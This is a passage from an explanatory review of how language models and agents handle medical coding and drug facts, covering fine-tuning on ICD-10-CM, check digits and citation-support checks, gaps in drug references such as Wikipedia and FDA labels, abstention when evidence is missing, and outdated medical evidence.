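Developers can also try to improve a model's memory of the codes by training it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on all 74,260 ICD-10-CM codes and their descriptions. They then gave the models the descriptions and asked for the codes. Exact matches rose from 3% to 97% for GPT-4o mini and from under 1% to 99% for three versions of Llama.

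The models had seen all these pairs in training, so the test measures memorization. Memorization is a reasonable goal for a closed list of codes, and the result shows that a model with one billion parameters can store all of ICD-10-CM. But accuracy fell when the input changed. When the words of a description were reordered, the smallest Llama got 36% right and the largest 78%. With several conditions in one sentence, the models got between 4 and 11% right. On whole notes, the Llama models scored close to zero, although the largest had scored 2% before the training.

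A second round of training, on reworded descriptions and on hospital notes, fixed much of this. The smallest Llama's first code was then right for 69% of the notes it was scored on, and 64% of its first four codes were right. Hou and colleagues examined 535 of the remaining wrong codes. In 42% of cases, nothing in the note supported the code, as when the model recorded tobacco dependence for a patient whose note did not mention smoking. Another 8% misread the context, for example by coding a past cancer as a current one. Fine-tuning made invented codes rarer but, much like lookup, still left real codes that do not fit the patient.

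Hou and colleagues' figures come from different notes and a different measure, so they do not show whether fine-tuning beats lookup. A classifier now being validated in South Australian hospitals gives some idea of what training alone can do at large scale. It learned from 500,000 hospital episodes and reached an F1 of 0.71 across all patients, but 0.58 on complex acute cases, according to *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*. Motzfeldt and colleagues argue that lookup has a practical advantage when the rules change, because a hospital can replace the reference files without retraining anything.

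### Facts that only the patient knows

Some errors persist because no reference work contains the deciding fact. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses a database of medical relationships to work out which fact is missing, and then asks the patient for it. In one test, models labelled a food as safe or unsafe for a person, but the question left out the person's health condition, such as diabetes. A simulated patient answered the agent's questions from a hidden record.

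On 487 questions, the agent raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 81.3% to 91.8% and GPT-5.5's from 88.3% to 89.3%. Three other models gained between one and three points. GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% without the agent and without knowing the condition, so the food alone must often have been enough to work out the answer, which left the agent little to add.

The same study had each model answer two questions 500 times to see how much its answers varied. The agent's decision stayed fixed through all the repetitions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 100% both with and without the agent, while Llama 3.3 rose from 50% to 100% with it and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59% to 100%. Because the test used only two questions, these scores don't show that the strongest models no longer need help.

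The gains were much larger when the models had to name a diagnosis from about half of a patient's symptoms. Across 1,034 simulated patients, the share of the models' first answers in the right ICD group rose from 27–46% to about 80%. The simulated patients always answered correctly, but real patients may not.

A coder working from a finished note can face the same problem. If the doctor has written "hallux valgus" (a bunion) without saying which foot, a search of ICD-10-CM will show separate codes for the right and left foot, but only the patient or the doctor can say which one applies.

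## How is a looked-up answer checked?

Checks of format and existence catch invented or withdrawn codes using only arithmetic and a list of valid codes. Checks of fit look for real codes that are wrong for the patient, and checks of support look for reasons that the cited source does not back. These last two kinds of error are harder to catch because the checks usually rely on a language model's judgement.

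### Format and existence

SNOMED CT calculates its check digit using the Verhoeff check. According to SNOMED International's *6.4 check digit*, this method catches more of the common typing errors than two older methods. In most of the settings that Born and colleagues tested, it would have caught more than 99% of the invented codes.

LOINC codes also end in a check digit, which can be worked out by hand. For example, GPT-5.2 gave the code 787-2 for the average volume of red blood cells. The digits of 787 in odd places, counting from the right, are 7 and 7. Written together they make 77, which doubles to 154. Putting the remaining 8 in front gives 8154, whose digits add up to 18. The next multiple of ten is 20, and the check digit is the difference, 2. ICD-10-CM codes have no check digit, so a program has to look up even a garbled code to find the error.

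A number can pass the format check even if nobody ever issued it, so the program also has to look it up in a release. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, notes that no single distribution contains every SNOMED CT code. National release centres publish the international edition with their own additions. An existence check therefore has to specify an edition and a date.

*Synthetic Hospital* discards the model's SNOMED CT numbers and searches for the name of each diagnosis or finding in the American edition of September 2025. It tries an exact match first, then the official map between SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM (for diagnoses only), then near-exact wording, and finally the closest name by embedding. Every number it returns is real, but the last step can attach a real number to the wrong concept because it accepts a similarity as low as 0.70 for diagnoses and 0.65 for findings,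 where 1 is a perfect match. The discovery gate of Yock and colleagues has a similar limitation because it accepts any code that a search has returned.

### Fit

A wrong code is often closely related to the right one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check for such near misses in ICD-10-CM. For each code a model predicts, a program collects codes with the same parent or grandparent in the tree, and codes one or two cross-references away in the index. A language model then reads the note and picks the candidate that fits best. In one case, a model had coded pain in the left knee as M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee. The correct code, M25.562, has the same parent, so it was among the candidates, and the check selected it.

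The team first tested this choice separately, with the right code always on the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 88% of the time among codes with the same parent and 82% among all the related codes. It did best when it saw the descriptions without the codes.

The full procedure had less effect. The table shows F1 on 120 outpatient notes before and after the check. The last column shows what F1 would have been if the check had picked the right code whenever it was among the candidates.

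| System that predicted the codes | Before | After | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.248 | 0.294 | 0.319 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.416 | 0.472 | 0.541 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.664 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.673 |

The check helped the two weaker systems and made almost no difference to the stronger ones. A rough calculation for Sonnet shows why. A check that picks correctly 82% of the time would also replace about 18% of the codes that were already right, lowering F1 by about 0.10, while repairing 82% of the near misses would raise it by about 0.09. Yuan and colleagues likewise conclude that a stronger system needs a more accurate check. In their introduction, they credit the check with a gain of up to 16 points for Haiku, but about 15 of those points came from fine-tuning the model on 67 notes.

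The procedure picks a candidate for every predicted code, so it has no obvious way to remove a code that should not be there. Models often add such codes. One model coded difficulty walking (R26.2) for a patient whose displaced spinal disc already explained it. *KREL* (2026) describes a check that can reject codes. A model compares each candidate with the note and with passages selected as evidence, then rates it supported, possible or not supported. The system keeps codes rated supported or possible, which reduces the risk of missing correct codes but may let in some wrong ones.

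### Support

A support check tests whether a cited source backs the claim attached to it. The best-known one in medicine is SourceCheckup, a program from Stanford University. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question about it.
2. The model being tested answers the question and lists its sources.
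3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single claims. For example, a sentence saying that a genetic iron disorder causes disease in 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of the variant becomes two claims.
4. A program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 judges every claim against every source. A claim counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

In this early version, GPT-4 with web search did best of five models. More than 99% of its links worked, but its sources supported only 69% of its claims, and every claim in only 54% of its answers. This was partly because over 20% of its answers gave no sources. For GPT-4 without search, 69% of links worked and sources supported 42% of claims.

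The final version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual claims were unsupported. These models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

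An unsupported claim can be hard to spot because the source is usually about the right subject. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy.

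A source can fail to address a claim, as here, or contradict it. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, separate these cases by asking a model whether a database implies the claim and then whether it implies the opposite. They tested Meta's Llama 3.3 with 15 questions on each of 100 clinical trials. When they gave the model only a trial's title, the database contradicted 31% of its answers and neither supported nor contradicted another 29%.

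For coding, the most important source is often the patient's own record. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence of a discharge summary against that record. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its alarms were correct. A model had planted the errors for the test, for example by changing "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis", and real mistakes may be subtler.

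### The support check in the severity agent

Ghasemnejad and colleagues adapted SourceCheckup for their agent, which sorts HPO terms by severity using PubMed abstracts. A program collects every sentence that ends in a reference from the parts of the agent's reasoning that deal with functional impact, severity and the conclusion. GPT-4o then compares each sentence with the source it cites and assigns a weight:

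| How well the source backs the claim | Weight |
|---|---|
| States it directly | 1.0 |
| Allows a valid medical inference | 0.9 |
| Gives weak support by inference | 0.6 |
| Gives no support | 0 |

A term's support score is the mean of these weights, and the program flags the term for human review if the score is below 0.5. The check is stricter than SourceCheckup in one way, because the cited source itself must support the claim. But it skips sentences without a reference, even though the agent's instructions require one for every factual claim.

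The share of unsupported claims was 5.7% in Tier 1, 6.7% in Tier 2, 7.2% in Tier 3 and 14.1% in Tier 4. These figures are well below the 30% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o with web search. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but Ghasemnejad and colleagues think a fixed set of sources and a required citation for every claim probably helped. The median support score was 0.96, and the program flagged 1,169 of the 10,652 classifications (11.0%).

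The mean score can be high even when the claim that decides the tier is unsupported. Suppose the agent makes four claims about an unusual facial feature. Three describe its shape and appear directly in the abstracts. The fourth, that the feature interferes with eating, has no support, but it is the reason the feature goes in Tier 3 and not Tier 4. The mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, so the program does not flag the term.

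### How many errors the flags could miss

The agent chose the wrong category for 9.6% of the 898 terms with expert labels. At that rate, about 1,020 of all 10,652 labels would be wrong. If the flags were unrelated to errors, they would catch 11.0% of the wrong labels, or about 110, and miss about 910.

This is only an illustration. The flags are probably related to errors, because an agent that finds little evidence is more likely to misjudge a term. There are also more flags than estimated errors, so the flags could in principle cover every error. Ghasemnejad and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the program flagged. The test set contains about 86 wrong labels, and anyone could use the team's published data to count how many were flagged. Without that count, the 89.0% pass rate should not be read as an accuracy rate.

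### Why support is not correctness

A classification can be wrong even if the cited sources support every claim. The sources may be false or out of date, or a claim may be true but irrelevant to the label. The agent's most common error is labeling a visible feature as an internal malformation, and in those cases the abstracts may well support everything it wrote about the feature.

Wu and colleagues state that SourceCheckup measures whether a source supports each claim, not whether the claim is correct, so a system could get a perfect score by quoting known sources word for word. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose. Its adequacy depends on factors such as the study's design, date and population. For example, an abstract about adults may give little information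 about how a feature affects infants.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the severity agent's claims and checked them. If it misreads an abstract when classifying a term, it may misread it the same way when checking the claim. A different model might have caught errors that GPT-4o missed. Wu and colleagues tested a narrower concern, that GPT-4 might favor its own answers, and found no sign of it. GPT-4 agreed with doctors on 88% of pairs from its own answers and on 89% of 100 pairs from Claude 2.1. This doesn't rule out that a model repeats its own misreadings when it checks its claims.

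### Models that check one another

Having several copies of a model discuss an answer does not reliably remove hallucinations. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three arrangements:

- **Panel.** Three copies answer as specialists, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
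- **Debate.** Three copies read one another's answers over two rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
- **Hierarchy.** Three copies propose answers, three more revise them, and another writes the final answer.

They tested these arrangements with four models on exam questions, questions about discharge notes, and a task of finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Another model counted the hallucinated claims in the reasoning behind each answer. Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons with a single model. The hallucination rate clearly fell in only four comparisons and clearly rose in eight, while the other 24 were inconclusive. All four decreases occurred with GPT-5.4-mini, and all eight increases with the other three models.

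Adding more copies made little difference, but using a stronger model for the final answer helped a lot. In the hierarchy, 14.8% of the claims that Meta's small Llama 3.2 made on exam questions contradicted the reference material. The rate fell to 4.4% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer, about the same as the 4.2% for GPT-5.4-mini used alone. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the better model, and the discussion seems to have added little.

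Jang and colleagues also showed each model the errors that the judge had found in its reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini then cut its factual contradictions by 53%, while Llama 3.2 did not measurably improve. This suggests that a separate checker can help by pointing out specific errors, provided the first model is good enough to correct them. None of the tasks was medical coding. The systems also could not search or use tools, so an agent whose checkers can look things up might do better.

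### Human reviewers

Human reviewers also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, three doctors judged 284 pairs of claims and sources, and any two of them agreed on 85.2% of pairs on average. That leaves considerable disagreement, given that two people guessing at random on a yes/no question would agree about half the time. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of pairs.

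The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81 to 88% of the time, or about 85% on average, the same as the doctors' agreement with each other. According to the methods section, the doctors scored whether GPT-4's decision was right. If they saw the decision first, this could have raised the agreement further.

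Doctors were more consistent when they confirmed that a claim had no support. They reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search that the checker had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the checker on 105. The checker was therefore usually right when it marked a pair as unsupported, but this review did not measure how many unsupported claims it missed.

The severity agent has the same gap, because Ghasemnejad and colleagues propose that curators check the flagged terms. Curators who check only those will miss any wrong label that was not flagged. They could estimate the number of missed errors by also reviewing a random sample of the 9,483 unflagged terms, ideally without seeing the agent's answers. If the flags were unrelated to errors, a sample of 300 would contain about 29 wrong labels, and a much lower number would show that the flags work.

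## What if the source does not contain the answer?

A support check needs a source that addresses the claim, and reference texts leave out many true facts. *Coverage*, the share of true facts that a source states, is low for contraindications. Wikipedia's drug articles name about one in ten, so if an article doesn't mention a danger, that is almost no evidence that the drug is safe. In tests, small open models correctly abstained more when they read a passage without the answer, but they guessed more when the passage came close to the answer.

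### What drug references leave out

Rayeed and colleagues measured coverage for 574 drugs. For each drug, they randomly selected three uses and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a public database that links drugs to diseases. A program searched for each disease's name or a synonym in the drug's English Wikipedia article, up to 40 PubMed abstracts and the drug's FDA label, the official prescribing information in the United States.

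| Source | Uses named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| FDA label, whole | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| FDA label, matching section only | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

The label rows cover the 472 drugs for which the team found a label. For those drugs, Wikipedia lists 11.0% of contraindications, about half as many as the whole label. The PubMed results cover uses better than harms, even though half of the search was specifically for harms. A single general search had found 10.2% of contraindications, so the extra searching helped little.

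The last row counts the uses found in the label's section on uses, and the contraindications found in its Contraindications section. The contraindications figure is tiny because that section lists formal prohibitions, while PrimeKG also counts warnings. Four annotators read a sample of sentences that named a contraindicated disease and classed more than 80% as warnings and about 10% as prohibitions. The warnings are spread over the label's other sections, including the boxed warning at the top, so an agent that searches only the Contraindications section will miss nearly all of them.

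### Comparing each drug with itself

Famous drugs have long Wikipedia articles and thousands of research papers. Longer articles tend to be more complete, and *Contraception in the German-language Wikipedia* found a correlation of 0.68 between length and completeness. A study that took its uses mainly from famous drugs and its contraindications mainly from obscure ones would therefore confuse the effect of fame with a difference between uses and contraindications. Drawing three uses and three contraindications from every drug already prevents this, and the odds ratio in the table further controls for fame by comparing them only within the same drug.

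Three uses and three contraindications make nine pairs per drug. In some pairs the text names only the use, and in others only the contraindication. Because every drug has the same number of facts, the odds ratio is simply the first count divided by the second, each added up over all drugs:

odds ratio = Σ (uses named × contraindications missing) / Σ (uses missing × contraindications named)

If an article names two of the three uses and one of the three contraindications, it adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the top and 1 × 1 = 1 to the bottom. A drug adds nothing to either sum if it is so famous that its article names all six facts, or so obscure that its article names none. Wikipedia's ratio of 2.43 means that, for the same drug, the odds that the article names a use are 2.43 times the odds that it names a contraindication.

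This removes the effect of fame but not of list length. PrimeKG has more than three times as many contraindications as uses, and no encyclopedia article will name dozens of risks. The gap on Wikipedia is 14 percentage points for drugs with three to five facts of a kind, but less than 2 points for drugs with 13 or more. When Rayeed and colleagues held the number of facts constant in a regression, the gap remained statistically significant, but the odds ratio was only about 1.5. Wikipedia does favor uses, though part of the twofold difference comes from list length.

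### Why coverage looks so low

Even the whole label names fewer than a quarter of the contraindications, which seems implausibly low for a document meant to warn doctors. One reason is that PrimeKG often lists a narrower subtype than the label does. For example, the boxed warning for ciprofloxacin names myasthenia gravis, but PrimeKG lists adult-onset myasthenia gravis. The program therefore records that the label names only the disease's *family*, a broader group that contains it, even though a doctor would say that the label covers the risk.

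*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a companion study by the same team, counted such cases. Wikipedia names only the disease family for another 15.5% of uses and 4.1% of contraindications. It mentions neither the disease nor its family for the remaining 64% of uses and 86% of contraindications. Narrow subtypes therefore explain a good part of the missing uses but little of the missing contraindications. Some of the remaining gaps may be artifacts, because the program misses paraphrases and ignores very broad disease groups.

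Earlier audits of Wikipedia were much more favorable. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) compared German articles on 100 drugs with two pharmacology textbooks. The articles contained 83.8% of the textbooks' statements, and 99.7% of their information was accurate. Coverage was most complete for the drugs' uses, at 91.3%. English articles on 50 drugs contained 93.1% of the statements in two English-language textbooks.

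These results are compatible with a coverage of 10% because coverage was measured against different sets of facts. Kräenbring and colleagues counted only statements that appeared in both textbooks, about drugs that every medical student learns, and these are the facts an encyclopedia is most likely to include. PrimeKG's long list includes many facts that a textbook would also omit. A student can reasonably rely on Wikipedia for the main points about a common drug, but a program that has to classify any drug and any disease will often need a fact from the long list.

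Audits with more demanding questions found larger gaps. In a 2008 comparison summarised by Kräenbring and colleagues, the professional reference Medscape had answers to 82.5% of a set of drug questions, and Wikipedia had answers to 40%. Contraindications were among the frequent omissions. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* (Pfundner, Schönberg and colleagues, 2015) checked 1,150 pairs of drugs with dangerous interactions. For 91.3% of the pairs, neither drug's article named the other drug. Many articles instead mentioned a drug class or an enzyme, which would let a pharmacist, but not most readers, work out the interaction.

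Kräenbring and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier audits, where articles on cancers, digestive diseases and surgical procedures contained few errors but often lacked depth. Most of these audits are more than ten years old, and the articles have changed since. In *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources*, Rambaran, Huynh and colleagues (2018) report that professional references also have gaps, and they warn against consulting only one.

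### What a silent page is worth

The coverage figures make it possible to calculate how much a silent page should change someone's mind. Suppose a pharmacist thinks it equally likely that a drug is contraindicated in a certain disease and that the two are unrelated. The drug's Wikipedia article doesn't mention the disease. Wikipedia fails to name 90.19% of true contraindications. It also fails to name 99.22% of unrelated diseases, because 0.78% of them turn up in the article by coincidence. The probability that the contraindication is real is now

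0.9019 / (0.9019 + 0.9922) ≈ 0.48

The pharmacist started at 50% and has learned almost nothing. If the article does mention the disease, the probability is

0.0981 / (0.0981 + 0.0078) ≈ 0.93

A mention is therefore strong evidence that a disease is a contraindication, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it isn't. The whole FDA label is only slightly better. It mentions 22.88% of contraindications and 2.82% of unrelated diseases, so if a disease is missing from the label, the probability that it is a contraindication falls from 50% to 44%. If Wikipedia, the PubMed abstracts and the label all omit the disease, the probability is still at least 42%, because together they mention only 26.7% of contraindications. A missing mention could lower the probability to 5% only if the source mentioned about 95% of contraindications.

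The 93% figure assumes even starting odds. If a disease starts with a 5% chance of being a contraindication, a mention raises the probability to about 40%, and no mention lowers it to 4.6%. The calculation also compares true contraindications only with unrelated diseases, not with diseases that the drug treats.

### What models do with a silent passage

Rayeed and colleagues also tested how models respond when a passage lacks the answer. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions, 450 about uses and 406 about contraindications. Each question offered five diseases and an option to abstain. Where possible, the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one. Three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B, answered each question from memory and then with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed. They did not test frontier models, which may have learned more of these facts and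 may respond differently when a passage lacks the answer.

The table shows the three models' average results, first from memory and then with the passage. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions that the team reports.

| Question | Passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Names the disease | 77% → 88% | 17% → 6% | 6% → 6% |
| Use | Names only its family | 51% → 42% | 40% → 32% | 9% → 26% |
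| Use | Silent | 43% → 32% | 27% → 13% | 30% → 56% |
| Contraindication | Names the disease | 31% → 46% | 32% → 13% | 36% → 42% |
| Contraindication | Names only its family | 21% → 22% | 37% → 24% | 42% → 54% |
| Contraindication | Silent | 18% → 9% | 39% → 15% | 43% → 76% |

On contraindications, accuracy rises by 14.2 points when the passage mentions the disease and falls by 8.9 points when it doesn't. Passages that don't mention the disease also reduce wrong answers by 24 points, because the models abstain far more often. Many of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses.

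The overall effect of retrieval depends on how often each kind of passage is retrieved. Weighted by the combined coverage of Wikipedia and PubMed, these results show accuracy on contraindications falling by 4 to 5 points and wrong answers falling by more than 20 points. An accuracy score alone would not show the drop in wrong answers.

When the passage named the disease, the models gained 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses, but they still got only 46% of contraindication questions right, compared with 88% for uses. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use written safety facts as well as they use written benefits, which is true of the gain but not of the final score. The wording of the question may partly explain the low contraindication score. It asks in which disease the drug "must not be given", while most of the sentences only warn of a risk, so a careful reader might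 also hesitate.

The passages were also better than a real search would produce, because the team cut each one around mentions of the right disease or its family. An agent can't do this because it doesn't have the answer yet.

### When a passage comes close

Research on general questions had suggested that extra text makes models abstain less. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is reasonable, since many of the passages contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passage was insufficient.

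The companion study by Rayeed and colleagues helps explain why their silent passages had the opposite effect. Joren and colleagues grouped all passages without a full answer together, whereas the companion study separated silent passages from those that name the family. On questions with equally close wrong options, the three models abstained 28.5 points more often with a silent passage than when answering from memory, and 14.7 points more often with a passage naming only the family. The models therefore answered more questions with the family-only passage than with the silent one, and about half of those extra answers were wrong.

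Different facts could have caused this difference, so the team also edited the passages for 130 questions. One version replaced the name of the disease with the name of its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer. With the family name, the models abstained 17.4 points less often and answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. The questions and options stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the family name itself makes the models more likely to guess.

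PrimeKG lists *Klebsiella* pneumonia as a use of moxifloxacin, but the passage said only that the drug treats pneumonia. All five models in this part of the study chose some type of bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining. This kind of error affects questions about uses in particular. Accuracy on those questions fell by 8.2 points with such passages because the models often picked a sibling of the right disease.

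Three simple remedies did not solve the problem. The models were nearly as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right answers, so a confidence threshold would leave most errors in place. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was no more precise on these passages than the 7-billion-parameter version. An instruction to abstain when the passage names only a broad category increased abstention by 15 points on those passages, but also by 14 points on passages that gave no answer and 9 points on passages that named the disease.

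A better remedy might be to look up the family in an *ontology*, a structured list of which diseases belong to which group. If a program knows the right family, the ontology gives it a list of typically 14 diseases, which contains the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the family is hard because a drug's article names several disease groups, including side effects and other uses. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the family from the page, the whole procedure recovered the right disease for only 26.8% of facts. Choosing from the list is also hard. When given the right family, the model picked a correct disease 35.9% of the time, compared with 46.8% for a program that ignored the drug and picked the most studied disease.

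In practice, the disease family may be a good enough answer. When the team removed the answer options from 120 questions, no model named the exact disease from a passage that gave only the family, but between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the family. Those answers are true and supported by the source, although strict scoring counts them as wrong. A label set with broader entries lets a model record what the source establishes without inventing more specific details.

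### Can newer models tell when evidence is missing?

Recent results show that the problem persists in larger models, though on different tasks. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused to answer up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested much stronger models without retrieval. The test removed the description of the patient from 100 medical exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". Grok 4.3 still chose a diagnosis or other concrete answer in 10% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15%, GPT-5.5 in 17% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 20%. The models were told in their instructions that such an option might be correct, so they may do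 worse without that hint. However, some questions may have been answerable without the description, so these rates may be too high. On a second set of shorter questions, the rate was between 86% and 92%, which Afrasyab attributes to questions that were still answerable.

A separate check can judge whether the evidence is sufficient before the model answers. In a study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples. But the models they tested still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the evidence was insufficient, mostly from memory, and always abstaining in those cases would lose the correct answers. The team therefore combined the check with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2 to 10%. Always abstaining might still be better in a medical system, because a reviewer has no source to check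 an answer from memory against.

### Choosing where to look

Benchmark results suggest that the choice of source may matter little in medical retrieval. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. It compared PubMed abstracts and textbooks with two collections of answers to the public's health questions, one from the open forum Yahoo Answers. Retrieval usually changed the score by one or two points, and scores with expert and lay sources differed by less than two points in most settings.

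The team concludes that models make poor use of what they read. Another possible explanation is that the sources lack some of the answers, because an average can combine a large gain on questions the source covers with a loss on the rest. This explanation better fits one result, on questions that experts wrote from PubMed articles. PubMed abstracts raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 21.7 to 27.4 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while textbooks raised it only to 22.1.

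The experiments in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* also suggest that looking things up helps more when the source suits the question. After textbooks lowered scores on the JAMA questions, the team tried StatPearls on 600 licensing exam questions. Searching only when the reasoning seemed to need it did better than not searching. The questions and the search procedure changed along with the source, so the improvement can't be credited to StatPearls alone.

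Rayeed and colleagues tested the choice of source for drug questions by replacing the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the FDA label. When the label named the contraindicated disease, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. But the label did not name the disease in 61% of the contraindication questions, and accuracy on those fell by 4.9 points. Across all contraindication questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error. On questions about what a drug is used for, label passages lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, since Wikipedia and PubMed cover uses better.

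These results support sending questions about contraindications to the whole label and questions about uses to Wikipedia and PubMed. But the improvement across all questions was only 1.5 points, also within the margin of error, and the test gave the program the type of each question. Using labels can also cause errors. A search for the acne drug tretinoin returned the label of a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin, and the program counted clindamycin's bowel disease warning as one for tretinoin.

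Rayeed and colleagues propose an agent that first checks whether the label mentions the exact condition. If it does, the agent answers and cites the sentence. Otherwise, it abstains and tells the user which source it searched. They have not yet built or tested the complete system.

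## What if the model's memory or its source is out of date?

A source may also contain an answer that used to be right. Whether an agent gives an outdated label depends on three dates: the day the model's training data ends, the day someone copied the source the agent searches, and the day the fact changed. For example, the American code for plantar fasciitis changed on October 1, 2026. A model trained on text from 2025 can supply only the old code, M72.2, from memory. An agent that searches the previous year's code list will also find M72.2, and the code will pass a support check because the cited list contains it.

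The end of the training data explains only some outdated answers, because models also give outdated answers about facts that changed years before it. A newer model may therefore not fix them all.

### Medical evidence that has changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested models' memory with reviews from Cochrane, which pools research on medical questions and updates many of its reviews as new evidence arrives. They turned reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 into 16,501 questions. A model had to classify the claim in each question as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the verdict changed for a third of them (512). In 2011, for instance, a review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded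 that they may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and resistance to the drugs increases.

The team asked eight models to give the verdicts on these 512 questions from memory, then scored the answers against both the old and the new verdicts. It repeated the test on five of the models with one PubMed abstract in the prompt.

| Model | Gave the old verdict | F1, old verdicts | F1, new verdicts | F1, new verdicts, with abstract |
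|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 0.339 | 0.337 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 0.267 | 0.341 | 0.388 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.354 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 0.293 | 0.332 | not tested |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 0.359 | 0.331 | not tested |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 0.363 | 0.353 | not tested |

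The models gave the old verdict in 32 to 41% of their answers, but this is hard to interpret because guessing randomly among the three verdicts would produce the old one a third of the time. A program that always answered "not enough information" would give the old verdict 46% of the time, since that was the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions.

Recall averaged over the three verdicts is a fairer measure, because any kind of blind guessing scores about 33% on it. The models scored 35 to 40% against the old verdicts and 31 to 39% against the new ones. Six of the eight did better against the old verdicts, so the models lean slightly toward outdated answers. But all the scores are close to 33%, so the models seem mostly not to have learned either verdict.

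The full set of questions gives somewhat better evidence. The average F1 of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues say that all the models' training data ends in 2023, which could explain a drop for the last two years but not for the years before. They suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, so they appear more often in training data. A search of OLMo 2's public training text found the titles of older reviews more often than those of newer ones.

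OLMo 2, the only model whose training text the team could search, doesn't fit this explanation, because it did better against the new verdicts than against the old ones. Newer reviews may also cover harder questions, which would produce the same decline.

Many of the Cochrane reviews that the models mentioned were about ten years old. PMC-LLaMA, a model with extra training on medical papers, mentioned Cochrane in 2,344 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o did so in two. GPT-4o usually wrote something like "studies have shown", so readers have no date to check.

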